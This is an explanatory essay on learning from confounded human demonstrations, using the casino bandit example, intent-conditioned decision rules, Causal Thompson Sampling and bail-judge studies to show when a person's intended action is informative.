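# Learning from confounded human demonstrations, and what intended actions reveal

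## How hidden causes distort what human choices show

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do from the recorded decisions of people such as drivers, doctors or traders. They either copy those decisions or infer which goals would explain them. But people also act on things that nobody records, such as a mood, a colleague's remark or the look of a patient. Some of these unrecorded factors affect the outcome of the action as well as the choice to take it, and are then called confounders. A confounder can make a good action look bad, or the reverse.

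The standard protection is to randomise. If a coin flip decides who takes which action, moods and hunches can't influence the choice, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the actions. Since 2015, however, some researchers in causal inference (the field that tries to separate causes from correlations) have argued that randomising loses useful information, because the action a person was about to take is a clue to the hidden cause.

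### The greedy casino

The example that started this work comes from *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015). A casino installs two slot machines, M1 and M2, and at any moment one is blinking and the other isn't. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) retells the example in more detail, explaining that sober gamblers are shy and prefer the machine that isn't blinking, while drunk gamblers prefer the one that is. The players don't know that drink and the lights influence them.

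Write D = 1 for a drunk player and D = 0 for a sober one. Write B = 1 when M1 is the blinking machine and B = 0 when M2 is. The player's choice X then follows the rule

X = D XOR B,

where 0 means M1 and 1 means M2. XOR, the "exclusive or", equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A drunk player who finds M1 blinking gets 1 XOR 1 = 0 and plays M1. A sober player who finds M1 quiet gets 0 XOR 0 = 0 and also plays M1. The other two combinations lead to M2. The casino hands out enough free drinks to keep half of its customers drunk, and each machine blinks half the time regardless of who walks up, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of all plays.

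The machines also have sensors that detect whether a player is drunk, and the casino sets the odds accordingly. These are the chances of winning:

| Player | Blinking machine | Player's own choice | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober (D = 0) | M2 (B = 0) | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober (D = 0) | M1 (B = 1) | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk (D = 1) | M2 (B = 0) | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk (D = 1) | M1 (B = 1) | M1 | 20% | 40% |

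In every row, the player picks the worse machine. Half of the people who choose M1 are sober and win 10% of the time, and the other half are drunk and win 20%, so their average is 15%. The same calculation for M2 gives 15%.

State law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check this, inspectors recruit players from the floor, pay them to play a machine picked at random, and count the wins. Each machine now receives players from all four rows, so the average is (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% for M1 and (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30% for M2. The casino passes, although its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires. Random assignment sends half of the players to the machine they would have avoided, where they win 45% of the time, and those wins raise the average.

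Both figures are correct. The 15% is the observational reward, E[Y | X = x], which is the average outcome Y among people who chose action x themselves. The 30% is the interventional reward, E[Y | do(x)], which is the average outcome when someone assigns x regardless of what people would have chosen. Without a confounder the two would be equal, and we could learn the interventional reward without running a trial.

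The two machines happen to tie on both measures, but the two treatments in the 2026 monograph's clinic example do not. The hidden cause is the patient's age, spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 minus some amount, say 0.2. If the treatments were assigned at random, treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients and treatment 1 would cure 20%. In the clinic's records, however, everyone on treatment 0 is older than 0.8, so none of them recover, while treatment 1 cures 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% of those who get it. Ranking the treatments by these records would put the worse one first.

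Confounding can also make an action look better than it is. In the 2015 paper, Bareinboim and colleagues imagine doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthy patients, not knowing that these patients eat better and would have recovered anyway. Poorer patients, who tend to react badly to the drug, seldom get it. The drug would then look more effective in data from the doctors' offices than in a randomised trial.

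### The casino as a causal model

To reason about such cases exactly, researchers write them as structural causal models. A model of this type has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- observed variables V;
- a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

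In the casino, U contains D, B and a random number between 0 and 1 that the machine draws on each play. V contains the machine played, X, and the result, Y, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The function for X is the XOR rule. The function for Y looks up the win rate in the payout table and returns 1 if the random number is below that rate. D and B are confounders because they enter both functions.

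Whether a variable is hidden depends on the observer. The casino's sensors record D and B perfectly, but the players, the inspectors, and an algorithm trained on the inspectors' files have no access to them. Bareinboim and colleagues state this generally in the 2026 monograph, where each agent has its own division of the world into what it observes and what it does not.

The operation do(x) replaces the function that produces X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. After do(M1), half of the players are still drunk and M1 still blinks half the time, but neither affects which machine people play.

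A counterfactual concerns a particular situation. Y_x is the outcome that would have occurred had the action been x, with the background unchanged. For a sober player in front of a quiet M1, Y_M1 is a win with probability 10% and Y_M2 is a win with probability 50%. The player sees only one of these outcomes, but the model defines both.

Counterfactuals let us separate what people were going to do from what they did. A person's intended action is the one they would take if nothing intervened, which in the casino is the output of the XOR rule. Their realised action is the one they carry out. On an ordinary evening the two are the same. During the inspection, each player still has an intended action, but the coin determines the realised one, and the inspectors never record the intended one.

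The two actions together define the intent-specific reward, E[Y_x | X = x'], which is the average outcome of doing x among people who were about to do x'. If x and x' are the same, this is the observational reward, because those people do what they were about to do. If they differ, we can't measure it by watching gamblers in the casino, because they always play the machine they were about to play.

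### Learners that watch people

A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown payouts, sees that action's result, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a confounded bandit, a hidden cause affects both the payouts and the action a person would pick unprompted. An algorithm that tries out M1 and M2 while ignoring the player's inclination repeats the inspectors' experiment, so its estimate of each machine's payout rate will settle at 30% however long it plays.

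A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations, possibly with some randomness. A demonstration records a person's actions during a task and some or all of what there was to observe, but usually doesn't include a score for how well the task went. Behavioural cloning trains a learner to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observations, and the learner then takes the actions it predicts. The imitation gap is the difference in expected reward between the demonstrator and the learner that copies them.

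Reward learning is less direct. The learner uses human behaviour or judgements to infer a function that scores outcomes or actions, then looks for a policy with a high score. When the evidence is demonstrations, this is called inverse reinforcement learning. It is appealing because a person may find it easier to drive well than to write down a formula for good driving. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that popular methods of both kinds assume the data include everything the demonstrator used to decide, an assumption that fails when there is a confounder.

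### The mirrored casino

Suppose a mirrored casino has the same table, but with the payouts of M1 and M2 swapped in all four rows. A sober player facing a quiet M1 still picks M1, but M1 now pays out 50% of the time and M2 pays out 10%. Sober players win 50% of the time on the machine they choose and drunk players win 40%, so the average is 45%. An inspector who assigns machines at random again finds a win rate of (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30% for M1, and the same for M2.

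| | Greedy casino | Mirrored casino |
|---|---|---|
| Players who choose M1 | 50% | 50% |
| Observational reward, either machine | 15% | 45% |
| Interventional reward, either machine | 30% | 30% |

The trial's results do not distinguish the two casinos. A learner that sees only which machines people choose cannot distinguish them either, whether it imitates those choices or infers preferences from them. Distinguishing them requires knowing how well people do when they choose for themselves, which demonstrations usually omit.

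Real decision makers can resemble either set of players, even within one profession. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city on the American east coast. When deciding whom to release before trial, the judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, which they frequently override. The economists measured misconduct, meaning that a defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested for a new crime. Misconduct can be observed only among released defendants, so the economists used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's own release rate.

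90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done alone. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. But both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so no one could have told from a list of their decisions which judges to trust.

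The parallel is limited because a judge who does worse than a good algorithm may not err consistently, as the greedy casino's players do, so doing the opposite of what the judge intends might not help. Even so, Angelova and colleagues found good evidence that the skilled judges drew on something outside the files. They built a second algorithm to predict each group's release decisions from the recorded information alone, which is close to cloning the judges. The skilled judges outperformed the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, while the less skilled judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, which suggests that whatever the less skilled judges added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

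### Four routes into the data

The payout tables are set so that players' inclinations are wrong in one casino and right in the other. In practice, the reason they are wrong or right matters, because a learner may have to act where the old pattern no longer holds. A hidden cause can enter human data in at least four ways.

Often the person knows more than the record contains. In an example from *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), a driver sees the speed limit and slows down, but the imitator has no access to the limit and cannot work out the right speed. Drones that film motorway traffic capture the position and speed of every car but miss the tail lights of the car in front, so a driver who reacts to those lights seems to brake for no reason. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening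 and Kwiatkowska (2025) give the example of airline staff who set profit margins knowing about seasonal patterns and outside events that the pricing dataset lacks. In each case, as in the mirrored casino, the choice carries good information that the learner has no other way to get.

A person can also have a bias that somebody else has learned to exploit. In the extreme version, the greedy casino, the owners need perfect sensors and odds that change from player to player. Weaker versions need only data on customers. MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (October 2026) relayed reports that the online gambling company trains a model on betting records to aim advertisements at people with a history of losing. Tupikova's *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers* (2026) describes a proposed class action in Boston that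 makes a similar, unproven accusation. The alleged scheme uses promotions, while the fictional casino uses payouts. But if the accusation is right, the same trait that leads people to bet badly also determines how hard the company encourages them to bet again.

A factor that biases decisions is a confounder only if it is also related to the outcome. In the bail study, the less skilled judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of a different defendant, who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That case is unrelated to how the next defendant will behave. It adds noise to the judge's intention, which then carries little information about the outcome. The casino's players are more useful to a learner than these judges because the casino sets payouts according to the same factors that sway the players. Their inclinations are always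 wrong, so a learner who knows this can do the opposite.

Some disturbances are invisible to everyone. A gust of wind turns a cyclist's handlebars and pushes the bicycle sideways, and the cyclist did not see it coming any more than the camera did. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, list wind, friction and payload among the hidden conditions that trouble robots learning from an expert. In the airline example of Shao and colleagues the disturbance is the cost of operating the flights, which fluctuates without the staff knowing it when they set their margins. Their model writes the recorded action as a sum:

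recorded action = what the expert's policy prescribes + unseen disturbance.

The dataset records the realised action but not the intended one. A learner that copies the recorded actions therefore copies the effects of the gust as well as the cyclist's choices. The gust also affects what happens next, so the swerve and the new position are correlated in the data as if the rider had planned them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls a hidden cause that the expert can observe "privileged information" and one that the expert cannot observe "confounding noise". A learner should recover as much of the privileged information as possible and remove the confounding noise, which is hard when the recorded actions combine the effects of both.

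The remaining possibility is that the person cares about something nobody measured. Every method that learns from results tries to maximise a recorded outcome, Y, which may omit part of what matters to the person. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this "omitted payoffs bias". In criminal sentencing, for example, judges ordinarily weigh just retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of a further offence, as *Man and machine* (2026) notes in its review of judicial decision making. If the data record only reoffending, a long sentence for a low-risk offender looks like a prediction error, even though the judge may have predicted the risk correctly.

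The casino example can be read this way too. Suppose some drunk players enjoy the lights and would accept a 20% chance of winning on the blinking machine over 40% on the quiet one. The payouts and the players' choices would be the same as before, so wins alone couldn't distinguish this preference from a mistake. An adviser who moved these players to the quiet machine would double their win rate but make their evening less enjoyable.

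Economists like to study bail partly because the law allows American bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. That leaves less room for other legitimate aims than in sentencing, though judges may still bring in their own. Angelova and colleagues tried several definitions of misconduct, including one weighted by social cost, and their results held up. Their survey of the judges also suggests that not every unrecorded motive is a value worth learning. The less skilled judges put far more weight than the skilled ones on demographic factors such as race, and less on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

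Ideally, a learned objective would rank actions as the person's full values would, including in conditions the data never covered. Knowing the intended action may help or hinder this, depending on which hidden cause produced it, and one person's record can easily contain all four causes. This leaves open when a learner should copy an inclination, correct it, or infer a value from it.

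## Choosing an action in light of the intended one

If somebody has recorded how people's actions turned out, the question of whether to copy an inclination or correct it has a definite answer. Suppose a gambler in the greedy casino is about to play M1. An adviser, who can't tell who is drunk or which machine is blinking, steps in to suggest a machine. A standard bandit algorithm would look for the machine that pays best when players are sent to it at random:

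choose the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)].

This is no help here, because both machines pay 30%. But the adviser also knows that this gambler was heading for M1. In 2015, Bareinboim and colleagues proposed comparing the machines only among people who share the same inclination:

choose the action a with the highest E[Y_a | X = x'],

where x' is the action the person intended to take. This is the intent-conditioned rule. It first appeared as the regret decision criterion, and the 2026 monograph calls it the counterfactual decision criterion.

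In the casino's payout table, people heading for M1 win 15% of the time on M1 but would win (50 + 40) / 2 = 45% of the time on M2, so under the rule they should play M2. People heading for M2 win 15% of the time on M2 but would win 45% of the time on M1, so they should play M1.

| Intended machine | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 15% | 45% |
| M2 | 45% | 15% |
| All players | 30% | 30% |

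The adviser should therefore send every player to the machine they did not intend to play, which triples their win rate from 15% to 45%. In the mirrored casino, the two win rates are swapped, so by the same rule the adviser should let every player use the machine they intended to play.

An adviser who knows the player's intention still cannot tell whether the player is drunk, since half of the people heading for M1 are drunk. Even so, an adviser who could see both the drinks and the lights would do no better than 45%, because in all four situations the better machine is the one the player does not intend to play. Other hidden causes may affect people's choices less, and then knowing the intention gives only part of the benefit of full information.

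The two actions in E[Y_a | X = x'] are easy to swap by mistake. Bareinboim and colleagues swapped the two machines once in 2015 when they put such an expression into words, but they have them in the right order in the 2026 monograph.

### Two incomplete data sets

The casino keeps its payout table secret, so the adviser has to estimate these figures from data. The adviser can get half of them by watching the casino floor, because the reward for going along with an intention is the observational reward. This step relies on consistency, the principle that if someone who chooses a drug recovers, they would also have recovered had an experimenter assigned them the same drug. Bareinboim and colleagues note in their reply to reviewers of the 2015 paper that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, although some practitioners regard it as an assumption. It could fail in practice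 if, for example, patients take a drug less reliably when someone else has picked it.

The other half is harder, because nobody on the floor switches machines and the inspectors kept no record of intentions. With only two machines, however, the floor data and the trial together are enough. Everyone in the trial had been heading for one machine or the other, so the trial's average for M2 is a mixture of two groups:

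E[Y_M2] = E[Y_M2 | X = M1] · P(X = M1) + E[Y_M2 | X = M2] · P(X = M2).

The trial gives the left-hand side, 0.30. The floor data show that half of the players head for each machine and that those who head for M2 win there with probability 0.15. That leaves one unknown. Solving for it, with x as the intended action and x' as the alternative, gives

E[Y_x' | X = x] = (E[Y_x'] − E[Y | X = x'] · P(x')) / P(x).

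In the casino this is (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45, which matches the table. In the mirrored casino it is (0.30 − 0.45 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.15. Together, the trial and the floor records are enough to distinguish the two casinos.

The identity is older than the work on bandits. A reviewer of the 2015 paper pointed to an earlier publication by Shpitser and Pearl, and the authors agreed that the algebra was not new. Pearl had once called it an "algebraic trick". They claimed its use as a guide for making decisions as their own contribution. The identity is useful in practice because neither data set has to include anyone's intention separately from their action, though the adviser still has to find out what the next player intends before applying the result.

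The two data sets must also describe the same kind of people. If the inspectors had recruited mostly sober players, their 30% would no longer be an average over the players on the floor, and the subtraction would give a wrong answer with no sign of the error. Small samples are a milder problem, but dividing by P(x) magnifies any error in the averages, so the estimate is least reliable for people with an unusual intention.

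### What the rule guarantees

If the learner knows the intent-specific rewards, following the rule never does worse on average than the best policy that ignores intentions. To see this, group people by their intended action x'. Giving everyone the same action a earns

E[Y_a] = sum over x' of P(x') · E[Y_a | X = x'].

The intent-conditioned rule earns

sum over x' of P(x') · (the largest E[Y_a | X = x'] over all a).

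Every term in the second sum is at least as large as the corresponding term in the first, so the total is too. Choosing between fixed actions at random doesn't help, because it yields an average of what they yield separately. The rule also does at least as well as letting people do what they intended, because each group then gets E[Y_x' | X = x'], which is one of the values the rule compares.

Without a confounder, the intended action carries no information about how any action would turn out, so E[Y_a | X = x'] equals E[Y_a] for every x'. The same action is then best in every group, and the rule does only as well as the best fixed action. Bareinboim and colleagues prove both results in the 2026 monograph. When they illustrate the advantage with the casino, they misprint the reward of a fixed machine as 0.15, but their table gives the correct value of 0.30. The rule therefore gains 15 percentage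 points over a fixed machine and 30 over the players' own choices.

However, confounding does not guarantee a gain, because knowing the intended action improves decisions only when the best action depends on it. In the clinic example, doctors intend treatment 1 for patients whose age is below 0.8 on the scale. Treatment 0 would cure 0.4 / 0.8 = 50% of these patients, against 25% for treatment 1. Neither treatment works for the oldest fifth. Giving everyone treatment 0 is therefore the best policy, and knowing what the doctor intended does not raise the cure rate above the 40% expected from a randomised trial.

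The guarantee also assumes that the rewards stay fixed. If the greedy casino noticed its customers doing the opposite of what they intended and swapped its payouts, customers following the same advice would win 15% of the time until the learner adjusted.

Above all, the rule needs a recorded outcome. Demonstrations without outcomes show how often people choose each action, P(x), but none of the rewards that the rule compares. The rule also does not help decide what Y should measure. If Y counts only wins, it leaves out any pleasure that players take in the lights. The intent-conditioned rule uses a person's choice as evidence of their circumstances and needs someone else to supply the objective, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses the choice as evidence of what the person wants.

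### Causal Thompson Sampling

The proof assumes the learner already knows the rewards. A bandit algorithm has to estimate them as it plays, and every play on a poor machine lowers its expected winnings. Thompson sampling is a popular way to handle this tradeoff. For each machine, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible payout rates, which narrows as wins and losses accumulate. On every play, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the machine with the highest draw. Machines it has rarely played therefore still get picked sometimes.

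Causal Thompson Sampling, which Bareinboim and colleagues devised in 2015, keeps a separate distribution for each combination of intended and realised action.

1. Before play starts, use the floor data to fill in the rewards for going along with each intention. Only the rewards for going against an intention remain to be learned.
2. On each play, find out which machine the player intends to use.
3. For players with that intention, compare the current estimates for staying and for switching.
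4. Handicap the machine that looks worse, by multiplying its draw by one minus the difference between the two estimates. With estimates of 0.15 and 0.45, the multiplier is 0.70.
5. Draw a payout rate for each machine from its distribution for this intention, apply the handicap, and play the machine with the higher result.
6. Add the win or loss to the record for that combination of intention and machine.

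The handicap isn't part of the intent-conditioned rule. It was added because it sped up learning in the paper's simulations, where the floor data make the early comparison fairly accurate. It could also prolong the effect of an unlucky start, since a machine that looks worse by chance is played less often, which leaves fewer results to correct the estimate.

### Two tests in simulation

The algorithm was tested on the greedy casino and on a second set of payouts, called "Paradoxical Switching". Players in the second example choose machines by the same rule as before. Those who intend to play M1 would win 40% of the time there and 60% on M2, whether drunk or sober. Those who intend to play M2 would win 30% of the time on M1. On M2 they would win 10% of the time if sober and 20% if drunk, or 15% on average.

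| Intended machine | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40% | 60% |
| M2 | 30% | 15% |
| All players | 35% | 37.5% |

The best policy is for each player to switch to the machine they did not intend to play. Players who intended to play M1 win 60% of the time on M2, and those who intended to play M2 win 30% of the time on M1, so switching gives an overall win rate of (60 + 30) / 2 = 45%. The overall rate is 37.5% if everyone plays the best fixed machine and 27.5% if everyone follows their inclination. Observational and randomised comparisons would each favour a single machine instead. M1 looks better on the floor, where its players win 40% of the time and M2 players win 15%, while a randomised trial would put M2 slightly ahead, at 37.5% to 35%.

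The two-machine identity recovers these rewards without the payout table. For players who intend to play M1, the estimated reward from M2 is (0.375 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.60. For players who intend to play M2, the estimated reward from M1 is (0.35 − 0.40 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30.

The experiment compared three algorithms over 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each: standard Thompson sampling, which ignores intentions; a version that takes the intention as input and treats it like any other piece of information; and the causal version. The measure of performance was cumulative regret, which is how many fewer wins an algorithm gets than a player who can see the drinks and the lights and always picks the better machine.

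| Average regret after 1,000 plays | Greedy casino | Paradoxical Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Intention as plain information | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The results for standard Thompson sampling are about what the payout tables imply. In the casino, any fixed machine gives up 45 − 30 = 15 wins per hundred plays, or 150 per thousand. In Paradoxical Switching, always playing M2 would give up 75 wins per thousand and always playing M1 would give up 100. A regret of 83.56 suggests that the algorithm played M1 about a third of the time, which is understandable because the two machines' average win rates are only 2.5 percentage points apart.

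The number of wins varied between runs with standard deviations of 14 to 18, roughly what luck alone would produce in 1,000 plays. Averaging over 1,000 runs reduces the error to about half a win, so the differences between the algorithms are real.

Most of the improvement comes from seeing the intention at all, which reduces regret by about 139 in the casino. The causal additions reduce it by a further 10. A learner that ignores intentions keeps losing 15 wins per hundred plays however long it plays, whereas the causal additions speed up learning that would have succeeded without them. The comparison doesn't show how much of that speedup comes from the floor data and how much from the handicap, because the causal version had both and the plain version had neither.

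### More than two actions

The trial's average for each machine contains one unknown when there are two machines and K − 1 when there are K, one for each group of people who would have chosen a different machine. A full table of intent-specific rewards has K × K cells, one for each pair of intended and realised actions. Floor data fill the K cells where the two actions agree, and the trial supplies K equations, one for each machine. With four machines, that leaves 12 unknown cells and only four equations.

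Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, tackle this with a casino that has four machines. The machines all blink together or not at all, and each combination of lights and drink leads players to a different machine. These are the win rates:

| Intended machine | M1 pays | M2 pays | M3 pays | M4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
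| M2 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| M3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| M4 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| All players | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 20% of the time, and players whose machine an investigator picks at random win 40%. Each player should instead play the machine after the one they intended to play, so a player heading for M1 would play M2, and a player heading for M4 would play M1. They would then win 60% of the time.

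An adviser can't learn this from the floor data and the trial. They show that people who were not heading for M1 win there 46.7% of the time on average, because (0.40 − 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.467, and the same is true of the other machines. An adviser who knew only this could tell players to switch to a random other machine, and they would win 46.7% of the time. To reach 60%, the adviser has to know which machine suits which intention. Forney and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate every cell, for any number of actions, by recording each person's intention and then trying different actions on people who share it.

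Doing this for each cell separately would waste information, because the trial fixes the average of each column. What the learner discovers about one group therefore constrains the others. Forney and colleagues use this constraint in two ways.

A cross-intent estimate fills in a cell from the other cells for the same machine. Suppose the learner wants to know how M1 pays for people heading for M4. It takes the trial's average for M1, subtracts the contributions of the other three groups and divides by the share of people heading for M4:

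(0.40 − (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50) × 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.60.

This is the two-machine identity with more terms to subtract. When the learner has only rough estimates for the other groups, the errors in those estimates carry over into the result.

A cross-arm estimate also uses data from another machine ("arm" is the usual term for an action in a bandit problem). Each machine's equation contains the share of people heading for M4, so the learner can calculate that share from M2, for example, and use it in the equation for M1. The other three groups contribute (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30) × 0.25 = 0.275 to M2's trial average of 0.40, which leaves 0.125. People heading for M4 win on M2 with probability 0.50, so they make up 0.125 / 0.50 = 0.25 of all players. The remainder for M1 is 0.15, so the estimated probability that people heading for M4 win on M1 is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60, the same as before. The learner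 repeats the calculation with each of the other machines and averages the results.

The agent then has three estimates for the same cell: one from the wins and losses it has recorded there, the cross-intent estimate and the cross-arm estimate. It combines them in a weighted average, giving less weight to estimates with higher variance. These combined values replace the plain draws in Thompson sampling.

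Forney and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 3,000 plays each. In the four-machine casino, their method had an average regret of 42.23, compared with 65.04 for the 2015 approach, which used floor data but not the trial. They also built a four-machine version of Paradoxical Switching, where one machine has the highest average in a trial but is the best choice only for people who already intended to play it. In that version, the regrets were 36.91 and 64.70. These reductions of 35% and 43% are useful, but small compared with the loss from ignoring intentions. Always playing the same machine in the four-machine casino gives up 20 wins per hundred plays, or 600 over the whole run.

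It is less clear that the learner needs both kinds of estimate. A cross-arm estimate amounts to a cross-intent estimate in which the learner infers the share of people with a given intention instead of counting them. Floor data already provide that count. None of the four algorithms that Forney and colleagues compared uses cross-intent estimates alone, so their results can't show whether adding cross-arm estimates helps.

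### The contextual-bandit objection

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's temperature, and learns which action works best for each value. A reviewer of the 2015 paper objected that if the player's intention can be measured in advance, the confounded bandit is "just" a contextual bandit. The intention is the context, and existing algorithms can learn which action works best for each intention.

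In their reply, Bareinboim and colleagues agreed that contextual-bandit algorithms can solve the problem if they treat the intention as a context, and called this "the essence of what we are proposing". They claimed three further contributions: the distinction between intended and executed actions, which earlier work on bandits had not made; a correct way to bring in observational data; and an algorithm that does both. In a footnote to the published paper, they add that not every variable is legitimate to adjust for when dealing with confounding, and that choosing one usually takes a deeper understanding of how the data arose than people have. The person's own inclination is a safe variable to adjust for.

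The footnote matters more for old data than for new. A learner that randomises its own actions can safely condition on anything it recorded before acting, even if it doesn't understand the causes, but someone analysing past records can't assume this is safe.

The 2026 monograph also replies that an ordinary context, such as a patient's temperature, can be measured whoever chooses the treatment, while an intended action normally shows up only as the action itself. If an algorithm or a coin flip is going to make the choice instead, someone has to interrupt the decision and record the intention first. This is a good reason to collect intentions deliberately, but once they are in the data, the learning problem is the same as with any other context. The monograph's own algorithm runs a separate copy of a standard bandit method for each intended action, which is what a contextual bandit would do.

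The objection is therefore right about the algorithm. The causal analysis is useful before the algorithm starts, because it shows that a seemingly redundant variable is worth recording and which cells of the table old data can fill. An engineer who only wanted to replace a doctor's inclination would have no reason to log it. The reviewer also complained that the plain contextual version in the simulations had not been given the floor data, and suspected that it would do at least as well with them. That seems likely, since the floor data would fill the same cells for either algorithm.

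Another reviewer noticed that both of the 2015 examples suit the method unusually well. In each, the best policy is always to go against the player's intuition, so a learner could replace M1 and M2 with two options, "follow the intuition" and "go against it", and soon settle on the second. The same reviewer asked what would happen if intuition were irrelevant. If M1 paid out 30% of the time and M2 70%, whatever the player intended, and half of the players intended to play each machine, following and opposing intuition would both win 50% of the time. A learner limited to those two options would miss the 70% available from always playing M2. Causal Thompson Sampling would find that policy, because it estimates each machine's payout separately for each intention. But it would have to learn that M2 is better twice, once for each group of players, and would lose some wins while doing so.

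The reviewers also called the data sets toy examples. The authors agreed and pointed to further simulations in an appendix, which cover other payout patterns. All of the regret figures above come from simulated players whose intentions the algorithm reads without error. These figures show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't indicate how often real people's inclinations carry this much information.

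### Extensions since 2015

Later work has mostly made the guarantees more general. For the learning problem, the 2026 monograph adapts a method known as UCB, for upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions the learner has seldom tried. Running one copy of UCB for each of K intended actions keeps the regret after T plays below

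C · K · √(T log T),

where C is a constant. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero. Without intentions the corresponding bound would grow with √K instead of K. With four actions, then, splitting the data by intention doubles the limit on regret, which is what the learner pays for the chance of a better policy.

The monograph also proves that in some environments any algorithm that ignores intentions must lose at least 0.5 per play, and cites the greedy casino as an example. But the loss in that casino is only 0.15. A loss of 0.5 requires harsher payouts, such as a casino where the machine a player chooses never pays and the other always does. If players split evenly between the machines, always playing the same one wins half the time, while the intent-conditioned rule wins every time.

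*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) gives a graphical way to check whether intentions could be worth using. In its example, a driver called Doc turns the steering wheel, and a computer called Rob senses the turn and controls which way the car goes. Skalnes draws the action as two variables. The direction Doc picks still depends on the hidden road conditions, while the direction the car takes depends only on Doc's choice and Rob's rule. Rob's intent-conditioned rule is then an ordinary policy that maps Doc's choice to the car's direction, so existing theory applies to it. This assumes that Rob senses Doc's choice accurately and that the road doesn't change in the meantime.

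If the graph shows that Doc's choice cannot carry any information about the reward, Rob gains nothing by sensing it. If the graph does show a connection, sensing the choice may help but doesn't always, as the clinic example illustrates. In a sequence of actions, overriding one can also change the next. If Rob overrides Doc's turn signal, Doc may steer differently, so nobody observes how he would have steered if Rob had left the signal alone. Skalnes shows how to estimate the results of Rob's rule despite this, but leaves open whether the data can also reveal what Doc would have done.

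Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, enlarge the set of available actions in another way. In their hospital example, a patient's report of their own health goes to both a doctor and an AI tool that produces a score. An ordinary intervention sets the report to one value for both. Park and Lee also allow the reports to differ, so that perhaps the doctor receives the patient's present condition and the tool receives the condition the patient might reach by exercising. The best action in this larger set can't be worse than the best ordinary intervention, since sending the same report to both is still an option.

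The argument has the same form as the dominance proof for intentions, but the rule differs. The experimenter fixes both versions before seeing what the patient would naturally have reported, so the action doesn't respond to anyone's inclination. Park and Lee also ask which of these actions an experimenter could carry out, because a mathematically well-defined action may be physically impossible. For example, if the doctor reads the tool's score, an experiment might require the tool to process two conflicting reports for the same patient at once.

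Statisticians call the intended action the natural treatment value, and some call rules that use it "superoptimal". Such a rule is only as good as the record of what people intended. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) warns that people who can't enforce their choice have little incentive to report it or even think about it, and that their answers may become unreliable after an algorithm has repeatedly overruled them.

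## Recording intentions and testing whether they are informative

An ordinary randomised trial, such as the one the casino's inspectors ran, throws away the information that the intent-conditioned rule needs. Counterfactual randomisation, the procedure that Forney and colleagues relied on for casinos with more than two machines, keeps it:

1. Let the player come to a decision in the usual way.
2. Interrupt just before the decision becomes an action, and record which machine the player was about to use.
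3. Pick a machine at random and have the player use that one.
4. Record the win or loss together with both machines, the intended and the realised.

Each group of players with the same intention is now its own randomised trial. Players who intend to play M1 stay or switch according to a coin flip, so drunk players are equally common on both machines, and the two win rates will converge to 15% and 45%.

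The interruption has to come after everything that influences the choice has had its effect. A player questioned at the casino door hasn't yet seen which machine is blinking, so their answer couldn't be used to predict which machine they will choose.

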